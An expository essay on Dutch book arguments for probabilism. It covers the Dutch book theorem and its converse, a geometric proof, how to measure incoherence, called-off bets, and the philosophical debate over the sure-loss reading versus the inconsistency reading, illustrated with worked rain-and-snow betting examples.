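# Dutch book and consequentialist arguments for coherent belief

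## Degrees of belief, bets and the Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book argument uses betting to argue for probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. If a person's degrees of belief break those axioms, there is a set of bets that they will regard as individually fair but that together lose money however things turn out. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and the argument treats openness to one as a fault in the beliefs. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes the betting argument as the most famous justification of probabilism. Other justifications start from good decisions or from accuracy and don't require a bookmaker.

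Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti found the argument at almost the same time. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it came out in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had a complete exposition by April 1928 and began to publish in 1930. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, concludes that Ramsey never heard of de Finetti and that de Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) contains the lectures he gave in Paris in 1935, and Gillies and many others work from that version. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, finds one anticipation of the underlying idea of probability as degree of belief, in a book review that Émile Borel wrote in 1924.

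Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, and without that name, which is one reason why people still argue about what he meant to prove with it. Hájek traces the term "dutch book" in print to a 1955 paper by R. Sherman Lehman, who reported it as bookmakers' slang for a set of bets that loses no matter what happens. Nobody knows why it is called Dutch. One story credits the shrewd merchants and actuaries of the seventeenth-century Netherlands, but Hájek thinks this is rather speculative.

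### From beliefs to prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone may have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads and a lower credence that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow. It is hard to say what these numbers measure. Ramsey considered the strength of the feeling that goes with a belief, but rejected it because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is sure that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", and bets give a way to express that extent as a number.

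A person's betting price for a claim is the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. De Finetti's followers call this price her betting quotient. The payout can be larger or smaller than 1. If the ticket pays S, then S is the stake, and someone with a betting price of q regards qS as a fair price for the ticket.

The bettor's willingness to trade in either direction matters a good deal. In Gillies's set-up, a psychologist asks a man for his betting price and only afterwards chooses the stake, which may be positive (he buys) or negative (he sells). If he knew he would be buying, he would gain by naming a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, by naming a high one. Because he knows neither, he does best to name the price he believes in. De Finetti ran a similar exercise on Italian football matches with his students and the porter,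 who nearly always did best.

The stakes must also be small compared with the person's wealth, or fear of ruin will distort the price. Ramsey preferred to state the stakes in utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome, while the early de Finetti used money. Gillies sides with the early de Finetti, arguing that a person can actually bet one pound on tomorrow's rain, whereas nobody has ever ranked all possible courses of the world. The choice makes no difference to the mathematics, provided that two tickets together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone.

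### A book against each axiom

The probability axioms concern a collection of claims that is closed under "not" and "or", so that anyone with a credence in A and a credence in B also has one in "A or B". Hájek points out that Dutch book arguments take this framework for granted and cannot establish it. What they are supposed to establish is that the numbers obey three rules:

- Non-negativity: P(A) is at least 0 for every claim A.
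- Normalization: P(T) = 1 for every tautology T, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The familiar rules that no probability exceeds 1, and that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), follow from these.

A bookmaker can profit from a breach of any of them. Suppose a person's betting price for some claim is −0.20, which violates non-negativity. She is then willing to sell the ticket for −0.20, which means paying somebody 0.20 to take it. She loses 0.20 if the claim is false and 1.20 if it is true.

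The argument for normalization is just as easy. Suppose her price for "it will rain or it will not" is 0.95. The bookmaker buys the ticket from her at that price, and since the ticket must pay 1, she loses 0.05. If her price is 1.10, he sells her the ticket and she loses 0.10.

The argument for additivity uses three tickets. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and she prices tickets on A, B and "A or B" at p, q and r respectively. If r is greater than p + q, the bookmaker sells her the ticket on "A or B" and buys tickets on A and B from her. She loses r − (p + q) whatever happens, because whenever her ticket on "A or B" pays, exactly one of the tickets she sold pays too. If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker reverses every trade and she loses p + q − r.

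### Rain and snow

Suppose it cannot both rain and snow tomorrow, and a person's betting prices are 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.80 for "rain or snow". Additivity requires the last price to be 0.70. The bookmaker sells her the rain-or-snow ticket for 0.80 and buys a rain ticket from her for 0.40 and a snow ticket for 0.30. Before the weather is known, she has paid 0.80 and received 0.70.

| Tomorrow's weather | Net cost of the tickets | Her ticket pays her | She pays on the tickets she sold | Result |
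|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.10 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Snow | −0.10 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Neither | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 in every case, yet each of the three trades is fair by her own credences. With a credence of 0.80 in "rain or snow", a ticket at 0.80 gains 0.20 with probability 0.80 and loses 0.80 with probability 0.20, so its expected value (the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability) is zero. The rain ticket and the snow ticket also have an expected value of zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses, each bet in every book above is fair at the person's own price, and the loss appears only when the bets are added together.

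To make a Dutch book, the bookmaker needs only her prices and the logical relations between the claims, not any knowledge of the weather. Inside information might let him win tomorrow, but it could not give him a profit in the cases he knows will not happen, and a Dutch book must profit in those too. As Hájek remarks, he could even make the right three trades by accident, and she would still lose.

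### The theorem

According to the Dutch book theorem, if a person's betting prices for any finite set of claims break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. The axiom-by-axiom recipes prove this when the person has a price for every claim in the collection. But people usually have prices for only a few claims, and several of those prices may conflict when taken together without plainly breaking any single axiom. The proof for the general case uses a matrix.

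List the claims that have prices, and list the states, meaning the most detailed ways things could turn out so far as those claims can tell them apart. For the weather the states are rain, snow and neither. Write a table M with one row for each claim and one column for each state, with a 1 where the claim is true in that state and a 0 where it is false, and write the prices as a column p:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad p=\begin{pmatrix}0.40\\0.30\\0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

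The rows stand for rain, snow and "rain or snow". A bookmaker who buys $b_i$ tickets on claim i (a negative number means that he sells) gains, in state j,

$$\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

A Dutch book is a list b for which this sum is positive in every column. The bookmaker in the example used b = (1, 1, −1), which makes the sum 0.10 in each of the three columns.

Prices are coherent if they fit some probability distribution over the states. That is, there are nonnegative weights $\pi_j$, summing to 1, such that $p = M\pi$. Each price is then the total weight of the states in which its claim is true. By the theorem and its converse, either such weights exist or a book b does, but never both. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses that the result is an "if and only if". If a set of prices admits no book, some distribution fits them, so no further test of the same prices could show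 them to be incoherent.

### Why there is always a book

De Finetti had a geometrical way of seeing why the theorem is true, which Pettigrew explains clearly in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*. We can treat the three weather prices as a position in a room. The price of rain is the distance along one wall, the price of snow is the distance along an adjacent wall, and the price of "rain or snow" is the height above the floor. Each state of the weather is also a position, where every ticket's price equals what it pays. Rain is (1, 0, 1), snow is (0, 1, 1) and neither is (0, 0, 0).

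Joining the three points gives a sloping triangle. Any point of the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights can serve as probabilities for the three states. The triangle therefore contains exactly the coherent price lists. In general, the coherent prices fill the convex hull of the states, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

The person's prices, (0.40, 0.30, 0.80), are a point just above the triangle, whose height at that spot is 0.70. Since the triangle is flat and has no dents, a plane fits in the gap between it and the point. This separating plane encodes a set of bets. Suppose a package contains $S_1$ tickets on rain, $S_2$ on snow and $S_3$ on "rain or snow". At a point of the room with coordinates $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, the package has the total value $S_1x_1 + S_2x_2 + S_3x_3$. At the person's own point, this is what she pays for the package,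 and at the corner for rain, it is what she receives if it rains. The points where the package has the same total value form a plane, and the direction at right angles to that plane is $(S_1, S_2, S_3)$, the list of tickets. So a plane with her prices on one side and every state on the other corresponds to a package for which she pays more than she can get back.

It remains to show that such a plane always exists, and the proof also finds the bets. Let c be the person's prices and let c* be the coherent point nearest to them in ordinary distance. Let her buy the package S = c − c*. Now look from c* towards c and towards any state w. The angle between the two directions cannot be less than a right angle, for if it were, a short step from c* towards w would lead to a coherent point nearer to c, and c* was supposed to be the nearest. Hence $S\cdot(w-c^*)\le 0$, where the dot means multiplying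 matching entries and adding up. Her result in state w is

$$S\cdot(w-c)=S\cdot(w-c^*)-S\cdot(c-c^*)\le -\lVert c-c^*\rVert^2 .$$

If c is not coherent, the right-hand side is negative, and she loses in every state. For the weather prices, c* is (0.433, 0.333, 0.767), and c − c* is one thirtieth of (−1, −1, 1). She sells rain, sells snow and buys "rain or snow", which is the original book with smaller stakes.

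Pettigrew also extends this picture to objective chances by replacing the states at the corners with the possible chance functions, each of which describes one way the chances might be. A person whose credences lie outside the new shape need not be open to a sure loss, but she will pay more for some package of bets than its expected value, whichever chance function is the true one. Pettigrew uses this to argue for the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should defer to known chances.

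### The converse

The argument so far doesn't show that obeying the axioms protects anyone from a Dutch book, because coherent people might be open to one too. In 1955 John Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book can be made against betting prices that obey the probability axioms. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) was aimed at theories of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, for which Rudolf Carnap and others had laid down the probability axioms without offering any justification.

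The proof is short. Suppose the prices are coherent, so that $p = M\pi$ for some weights π. Take any finite set of bets b whatever, and average the bookmaker's gain over the states with those weights:

$$\sum_j \pi_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)=\sum_i b_i\,\big((M\pi)_i-p_i\big)=0 .$$

The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If the bookmaker gained in every state, his weighted average gain would be positive. But it is zero, so there is at least one state in which he does not gain.

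The corrected weather prices could be, for example, 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.70 for rain or snow, with weights of 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.30 for neither. A bookmaker who buys a rain ticket and sells a rain-or-snow ticket gains 0.30 if it rains, loses 0.70 if it snows and gains 0.30 if it does neither. The weighted average is 0.12 − 0.21 + 0.09, which is zero, and any other combination of trades at those prices also averages zero.

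Pettigrew states a stronger converse, that a coherent person will never accept bets that lose in some state and gain in none. This holds only if her prices fit some distribution that gives every state a weight above zero. For example, a price of 0 for rain is coherent even when rain is possible, but someone with that price will give away a rain ticket for nothing. She then loses 1 if it rains and breaks even if it does not. The argument uses only the weaker result, that coherent prices never lead to a loss in all states, which does not need this condition.

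Prices are coherent only relative to the columns of M, which list the possible states, so someone has to decide which columns to include. Prices of 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.60 for "rain or snow" are open to a Dutch book if rain and snow exclude each other. If both can fall on the same day, the prices are coherent, with a probability of 0.10 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives subtler cases. If normalization covers only the tautologies of elementary propositional logic, a person can satisfy the axioms and still face a certain loss by betting against "if b has property F, then something has property F", which is a logical truth but not one of those tautologies. If the axiom is extended to every logical truth, she can still face a certain loss by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over". To be sure of spotting every impossible column, a person would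 need to be logically omniscient, that is, certain of every logical truth and able to recognize every logical consequence. Hájek accepts this, writing that the rationality at issue is an ideal suited to logically omniscient agents and not to human beings.

The restriction to finitely many bets also matters. Modern probability theory normally includes countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom to an infinite list of claims $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ of which no two can both be true. Ernest Adams proved a Dutch book theorem for it in 1962, but the book may contain infinitely many bets, and it is much less clear that a person who likes each bet must like them all together. Hájek reports an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden.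 Each further piece is worth taking, but taking them all is a disaster. De Finetti rejected countable additivity, partly because it rules out giving every positive integer the same probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to 0 if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive.

### How large a loss

Some sets of prices are more incoherent than others. The amount that a bookmaker can win doesn't measure this, because he can double it by doubling every bet. We can instead measure incoherence by the largest profit that he can guarantee with a total stake of 1, counting both tickets bought and tickets sold. The book against the weather prices used three tickets and won 0.10, so with a third of a ticket on each claim it wins 0.10/3, or about 0.033.

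No other book with a total stake of 1 guarantees the bookmaker a larger gain, because the distance from the person's prices to coherent ones limits what he can guarantee. The prices (0.433, 0.333, 0.767) are coherent and differ from hers by 0.033 on each ticket. If she used these prices, every set of bets would have an expected gain of zero under the matching probabilities. Her actual prices are better for the bookmaker by at most 0.033 a ticket, so with that stake his expected gain under those probabilities is at most 0.033, and his guaranteed gain can't be larger than his expected gain.

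No coherent prices are closer than these, if distance is measured by the largest error on any one ticket. The person's price for "rain or snow" is 0.10 above the sum of the other two. To remove that gap, the changes to the three prices must total at least 0.10, so at least one price must move by at least a third of that. The largest guaranteed loss equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices.

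This is no accident of the example. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove it for any finite set of claims:

$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\big|(M\pi)_i-p_i\big| .$$

The left side is the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, and the right side is the distance. The proof can be understood as a game in which the bookmaker picks the stakes b and a rival, who wants to keep the bookmaker's expected gain down, picks the weights π on the states. If the bookmaker moves first, the rival puts all the weight on the state that is worst for the bookmaker, so the bookmaker's best guaranteed profit is the left side. If the rival moves first, the bookmaker compares the coherent prices Mπ with the person's prices p and puts his whole unit on the ticket with the largest difference. The rival therefore chooses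 π to make the largest difference as small as possible, which gives the right side. The expected gain is linear in b and linear in π, so by the minimax theorem the order of moves makes no difference and the two sides are equal.

Finding the best book is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Andrews notes that a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of claims and states. Andrews and Sarkar apply it to forecasts from language models. One of their cases has the same structure as the rain-and-snow example. A model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the range that joins them. Betting a third of a unit on each claim guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

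The number is a limited measure of what is wrong with someone's credences. It depends on which claims have prices. The weather prices are coherent when the only tickets are rain at 0.40 and snow at 0.30, and the incoherence appears only when the rain-or-snow ticket is included. Adding claims can raise the measure but never lower it. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent and is still coherent.

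### Called-off bets

People also have conditional credences, such as a credence in rain given that something falls from the sky at all. Probability theory ties these to ordinary credences by the ratio rule:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}\qquad\text{provided that }P(B)>0 .$$

Andrey Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became standard, introduced the rule as a definition. De Finetti instead defined conditional credence in terms of bets, so he had to prove the rule. A called-off ticket on A given B pays 1 if A and B are both true and 0 if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the bet is called off and the buyer gets her money back. A person's conditional credence in A given B is her betting price for that ticket. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.

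The ratio rule follows because a combination of ordinary tickets has the same payoffs as a called-off ticket. Suppose the called-off ticket costs x. Its buyer gets 1 if A and B are both true, a refund of x if B is false, and nothing otherwise. One ordinary ticket on "A and B" and x tickets on "not B" give the same payoffs. For the prices to match, x must equal P(A and B) + x(1 − P(B)), which rearranges to the ratio rule.

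A person who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book, and Gillies gives the stakes for it. Let the price of rain be 0.40 and the price of "rain or snow" be 0.70. The conditional price of rain, given rain or snow, should be 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, but suppose she sets it at 0.50. The bookmaker sells her a rain ticket for 0.40. He then buys from her a called-off ticket for 0.50 and half a ticket on "rain or snow" for 0.35, which leaves her 0.45 ahead before the bets are settled.

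She loses 0.05 overall whatever the weather. If it rains, she collects 1 on her rain ticket, pays 1 on the called-off ticket and pays 0.50 on the half ticket. If it snows, she pays only the 0.50 on the half ticket. If it does neither, she refunds only the 0.50 she took for the called-off ticket. If the conditional price were above 0.57, the bookmaker would take the other side of each trade.

She posts all of these prices today. The called-off bet fixes what she should pay now for a ticket on rain that counts only if something falls. A separate argument is needed to justify a rule for what her credence in rain should be tomorrow, once she has seen that something is falling.

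### The premises in order

With the mathematics in place, the argument for probabilism has four premises:

1. A person's credences set her betting prices. If her credence in a claim is p, she regards p as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket on it, and she values a package of tickets at the sum of their prices.
2. If betting prices break the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at those prices.
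3. If betting prices obey the axioms, there is no such book.
4. To be open to a Dutch book, when one could have avoided it by being coherent, is a defect of reason.

The conclusion is that credences that violate the probability axioms are irrational. Pettigrew combines the theorem and its converse into one premise because both follow from the same geometric result. Older presentations often omit the converse, which Hájek thinks is a serious omission. He points out that everyone who violates the axioms will die, but that this is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too.

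Nobody disputes the theorem or its converse for a given list of states and a finite set of bets. The disputes are about the argument's other premises. Many critics deny that a credence commits anyone to trade at the matching price, or that a package of bets is always worth the sum of its parts. There are two objections to the last premise. The theorem guarantees a loss only if someone places the bets, so a person who never meets a bookmaker, or who declines to deal with one, loses nothing. A loss of money also looks like a practical misfortune, whereas the probabilist wants to show that the person has gone wrong as a believer.

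## What a Dutch book shows: exposure to loss or contradictory valuations

A person with the incoherent prices for rain, snow and "rain or snow" loses 0.10 whatever the weather, but only if somebody trades with her. Philosophers have given two explanations of why she should care. On the sure-loss reading, her credences leave her open to exploitation, which is a practical reason to change them. On the inconsistency reading, she values the same thing in two conflicting ways. The bookmaker's trades reveal this conflict, but it would exist even if nobody offered her a bet.

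### When betting is unavoidable

Ramsey thought that, in a sense, people bet all their lives. Someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and she would stay at home if she had too little confidence that it would. On this view, people can't avoid the argument by refusing to gamble, because staying at home is also a bet.

De Finetti tied belief to betting even more closely by defining a credence as a betting price. He did so because he thought a quantity has no meaning until someone explains how to measure it. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, quotes his view that without such a definition the concept would have "remained at the level of verbal diarrhoea". If de Finetti was right, a person's prices cannot misrepresent her credences, because her credences are those prices.

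He also proposed basing the theory on a game, which Hájek describes in simplified form. The Agent names a number for each of several states, exactly one of which will occur. The Dutchman sees the numbers and chooses a positive or negative stake for each state. The Agent then receives the best result she could get from those bets in any state, and the Dutchman receives the negative of it. Suppose she names 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.40 for neither, which add up to 1.10. The Dutchman sells her one ticket on each state for a total of 1.10, and exactly one ticket pays 1. Her best result is therefore a loss of 0.10, and he can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. If her numbers obey the probability axioms, she doesn't lose in every state whatever stakes he chooses, so he can do no better than to stake nothing.

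Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1976) tried to extend the Dutch book argument from people who are forced to bet to everyone. Susan Vineberg's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books describes the strategy as having two steps. The first considers a person who must post her prices and then let her opponent choose the stakes and which side of each bet she takes, with only money at issue. Incoherent prices are plainly irrational in that situation. The second step infers that what is irrational under compulsion is irrational in general. This has some appeal, because being forced to bet doesn't change a person's evidence about the weather, and it would be odd if the rational credence in rain depended on whether she had to bet.

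But someone who is forced to bet at incoherent prices will not necessarily lose. Her opponent might pick the directions of the bets that make her win. As Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pointed out in 1979, he might also fail to see that a book is available if finding it requires a very complicated logical truth. To guarantee a loss, we must also assume that the situation is competitive, meaning that each side tries to gain as much as it can, and that the opponent plays optimally. She will then certainly lose, and she will go bankrupt if the stakes are unlimited.

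So the sure-loss reading is strongest when the person has no choice about betting and her opponent is both greedy and competent. Even then, she has reason to post coherent prices, but she can do that without her confidence matching them. Suppose she must price a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. A price of 0.50 guarantees a loss, while 0 or 1 gives her a chance of escaping one, so she might sensibly post 1 while remaining only half confident that the claim is true.

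### No bookmaker, or no deal

In ordinary life, people are seldom forced to bet, and they seldom face an opponent who can exploit incoherent credences. A passenger on her way to the station is really gambling that her train will run, but the railway does not set its fares to exploit contradictions in her credences.

Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the danger of going to Venice. Staying away removes any possibility of a painful death in Venice, but that is a reason to stay away only if such a death is reasonably likely. Similarly, a person who wants to avoid losses needs to worry about Dutch books only if she gives some credence to there being a malicious bookmaker who will take whichever side of each bet he needs. Probabilists don't claim that reason alone settles whether such people exist. Most of us rightly believe that there are none in our neighbourhoods, and if one did turn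 up, we could decline his offers.

Some gambles are worse than a guaranteed loss. Hájek notes that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. A person with coherent but foolish credences might avoid the sure loss and still take the gamble.

Suppose, though, that bookmakers were everywhere and nobody could refuse to deal with them. Incoherence would then cost people money, but that would not show that anything was wrong with their beliefs as beliefs. Christensen made this point in 1991 by imagining a Bayesian Thought Police who torture everyone who breaks the probability axioms. People would have an excellent reason to obey the axioms, but not the kind probabilists are looking for, because the same police could just as well enforce the opposite rule.

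### The Czech book

Hájek has an objection that applies even to people who enjoy betting. If the person reverses every trade in the original book against the weather prices, she sells a rain-or-snow ticket for 0.80 and buys a rain ticket for 0.40 and a snow ticket for 0.30. The ticket payoffs cancel out, so she gains 0.10 whatever the weather. Hájek calls a set of bets like this a Czech book.

The reversal works in general because each bet in a Dutch book is fair at the person's own prices, so she is willing to take either side. Incoherent prices therefore always allow a Czech book, while coherent prices never do, because fair bets at coherent prices average out to zero. An argument with the same form as the Dutch book argument then leads to the opposite conclusion, that one ought to be incoherent, because only incoherent people can have guaranteed gains.

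Nobody accepts that conclusion, but it is a problem for anyone who would reject a set of credences merely because it makes a sure loss possible. Hájek's *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* (2008) extends the complaint to three other well-known arguments for probabilism, including one from accuracy. Each starts from a theorem that non-probabilistic credences have some bad feature. He holds that each argument is invalid as formulated, because there is also a mirror-image theorem.

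He repairs the Dutch book argument by changing the assumption about which bets people accept. The usual version considers only bets at exactly the person's price. But someone who would pay 0.40 for a rain ticket would surely pay 0.35, and someone who would sell one for 0.40 would surely sell it for 0.45. He therefore assumes that a person accepts every bet she considers fair or favourable.

The sure loss remains peculiar to incoherent people. They are still open to Dutch books, because fair bets are among the fair-or-favourable ones. To see that coherent people are still safe, suppose that a person's prices are $p=M\pi$, that she buys $a_i$ tickets on claim i (a negative number means that she sells), and that the other party offers the price $o_i$. Her average result over the states, weighted by π, is

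$$\sum_j \pi_j\sum_i a_i\,(M_{ij}-o_i)=\sum_i a_i\,(p_i-o_i)\;\ge\;0 .$$

No term in the last sum is negative, because she buys only at or below her price and sells only at or above it. If her average result isn't negative, she can't lose in every state.

However, the sure gain is now available to everyone. Someone with coherent prices of 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.70 for "rain or snow" will buy the first ticket at 0.35, buy the second at 0.25 and sell the third at 0.75. She gains 0.15 whatever the weather, because the payouts cancel. She would also accept all three trades in the Czech book above, since two are fair at her prices and the third is favourable.

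| Person's prices | Bets she accepts | Can she face a sure loss? | Can she get a sure gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Fair | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent | Fair | No | No |
| Incoherent | Fair or favourable | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent | Fair or favourable | No | Yes |

The last two rows restore the asymmetry that the argument needs. Incoherence has a disadvantage that coherence doesn't, and it no longer has an advantage of its own to offset it.

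The repair doesn't address the problem that there may be no bookmaker. It also allows for odd circumstances in which incoherence pays. Vineberg imagines a forced betting situation in which the other party chooses the direction of each bet so that incoherent people win. If this party trades only at the exact prices people post, someone who knows this should post incoherent prices, and coherent people will get nothing from the trades. Whether incoherence is a good policy is then an empirical question rather than a logical one, because it depends on who the other bettors are.

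### One option at two prices

In a brief remark, Ramsey wrote that someone who broke the laws of probability would violate the laws of preference. Such a person's choices would depend on the wording of his options, which Ramsey thought absurd. Ramsey then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against him, but the objection doesn't rest on the resulting loss. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds it at least very plausible that Ramsey meant the book to illustrate a situation that was already bad.

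The weather prices illustrate what he meant. A rain ticket and a snow ticket together pay 1 if it rains, 1 if it snows and nothing if it does neither. A rain-or-snow ticket pays the same. The person values the pair of tickets at 0.70 and the single ticket at 0.80, so how much she will give for this prospect depends on its description. The bookmaker can therefore sell it to her under the description she prefers, buy it back under the other and keep the difference of 0.10.

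Brian Skyrms revived this interpretation in the 1980s. He argued that the laws of probability are conditions for evaluating betting arrangements consistently, however one describes them. On this view, it hardly matters that cunning bettors are rare, or that a rational person need not always behave as if she were facing one. In *Coherence* (1987), Skyrms says these worries concern the "dramatic device" and not the underlying logic. To show that logic, he makes the payoffs ounces of gold and assumes that only gold matters and that each ounce is worth as much as the last.

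Armendt calls this fault divided-mind inconsistency, which a person has if she gives "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. He doesn't try to derive its badness from anything else, including the advice to pursue one's goals effectively, and he thinks it would be hard to find a more basic principle. This makes his position much easier to defend than the sure-loss reading. If an eccentric offers a fortune to anyone with incoherent credences, Armendt can agree that it may be sensible to take the money. The reward outweighs the flaw without removing it, just as a large enough prize could make it worth believing something absurd. He also doesn't have to call incoherent people crazy or blameworthy, since the inconsistency may be minor or arise in a complicated situation.

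Another objection is that betting takes time, so a person who sells at 0.70 and buys at 0.80 might have changed her mind in between. Armendt replies that one could excuse any contradiction this way. Stating beliefs also takes time, but when someone asserts a claim and then denies it, we don't usually conclude that he must have changed his mind halfway. Beliefs can last from one moment to the next, and the bookmaker story only requires them to last through the trades.

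Hájek is less sure that "inconsistency" is the right word. A chef is inconsistent if his soup varies, but that has nothing to do with logic. Having two valuations where one would do looks at first like this sort of inconsistency. It becomes a logical matter only if both valuations are of the same thing, and two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences. The person may have contradicted herself, or she may only have failed to notice that the sentences are equivalent.

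### Incoherence without a double price

Some incoherent people don't give the same thing two different values. Vineberg mentions someone who is equally confident in every claim. If that confidence is 0.50, equivalent claims get equal numbers, however they are worded. But this person violates normalization, because they are only half confident that it will rain or not rain.

Armendt's defenders can reply that a ticket that pays 1 if it will rain or not rain is just a promise of 1, which the agent presumably values at 1. So she does value one thing at both 0.50 and 1, provided she recognizes that the ticket is a promise of 1. We may be happy to assume this for an obvious tautology, but it is harder to assume for Fermat's Last Theorem if she hasn't heard of the proof.

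Additivity raises a different difficulty. A rain ticket and a snow ticket are the same option as one rain-or-snow ticket only if their value together is the sum of their separate values. This assumption about value doesn't follow from having credences in rain and snow. Armendt considers this an important criticism that his reading still has to meet. According to Vineberg, Armendt suggests that the assumption generally holds and suits the argument's purposes.

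An example of Richard Pettigrew's shows, I think more clearly than either of these, that a double price is not essential to incoherence.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. A bookmaker can sell him a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if Sarah is both, and buy from him a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 if she is an astrophysicist. Joachim loses 1.30 if Sarah is an astrophysicist but not an activist, and 0.30 otherwise.

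Joachim has put a higher price on the conjunction ticket than on the "astrophysicist" ticket, although the conjunction ticket can never pay more and might pay less. The tickets are different options, because only the "astrophysicist" ticket pays in the case of "astrophysicist but not activist". A third ticket on that case, together with the conjunction ticket, is equivalent to the "astrophysicist" ticket. But if Joachim prices the third ticket at −0.30, the sums agree, so he has a negative price for a ticket that cannot cost him anything to own, but no option has two prices.

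Ramsey's wording fits this case better than Armendt's. He spoke of violating the laws of preference, and one of those laws forbids preferring a sure prize to a gamble between that prize and a better one. Joachim's fault is much the same. But on Ramsey's wording, every law of preference has to count as a law of consistency. Hájek finds this plausible for transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C), but less so for the continuity conditions, which theorists add mainly to ensure that utilities are real numbers.

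### Fair odds without a willingness to bet

Christensen also objects that Ramsey's and Skyrms's approach puts the fault in the wrong place. If someone is more confident of P than of "P or Q", the trouble seems to lie fundamentally in what she thinks about P and Q, rather than in her preferences among betting tickets. Christensen asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs but no preferences. Those who thought P likelier than "P or Q" would still be making a mistake, and it is hard to explain that mistake by how they would bet if they came to have preferences.

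De Finetti would deny that such beings have credences. Christensen replies that few people now accept operational definitions of this kind, even for length and temperature. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, might still want to treat betting preferences as part of what belief is. But on their view a strong belief in P is also partly constituted by its links to other beliefs, including a strong belief in "P or Q". Probabilism is interesting only if those links can fail, since otherwise nobody could be incoherent. If a belief can exist without its usual links to other beliefs, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't exist without its usual links to preferences.

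Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had already tried to remove the willingness to bet from the argument. On their account, a person's credence corresponds to the odds she thinks favour neither side, and she can regard odds as fair in this sense without wanting to bet at them. Suppose she regards each of the three trades in the weather book as fair. If fair trades add up to a fair package, the package favours neither side. But the bookmaker is certain to gain 0.10 from it, so her three judgments can't all be true. This is very close to ordinary logical inconsistency, and Howson and Allan Franklin concluded in 1994 that the probability axioms "are no more than (deductive) logic".

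However, a credence is not a judgment about odds. Someone may have credences and lack the concept of a fair bet. She may also have a credence of 0.50 in a claim while knowing that 0.50 is not the fair price for a bet on it, if she knows that the claim is either logically true or logically false. Christensen adds that a credence can fail to produce the matching judgment about odds, just as it can fail to produce the matching preference. If so, a contradiction among judgments about odds is at most a symptom of a defect in the credences. Maher's *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997) examines Howson and Urbach's defence along with Christensen's and a similar one by Geoffrey Hellman. According to Vineberg, Maher argued that Howson and Urbach cannot avoid relying on preference and utility by explaining fairness through a basic notion of advantage.

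Christensen's own proposal is weaker still. A credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, in the sense that it justifies evaluating them as fair, other things being equal. For example, a credence of 2/3 sanctions risking $200 to win $100. The person need not accept the bet, since she may dislike risk or need the $200, and she need not have any opinion about it. The argument then goes:

1. A person's credences sanction the corresponding odds as fair.
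2. If somebody could work out, without any knowledge of the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
3. If one set of credences sanctions each of those odds, there is something wrong with the credences.

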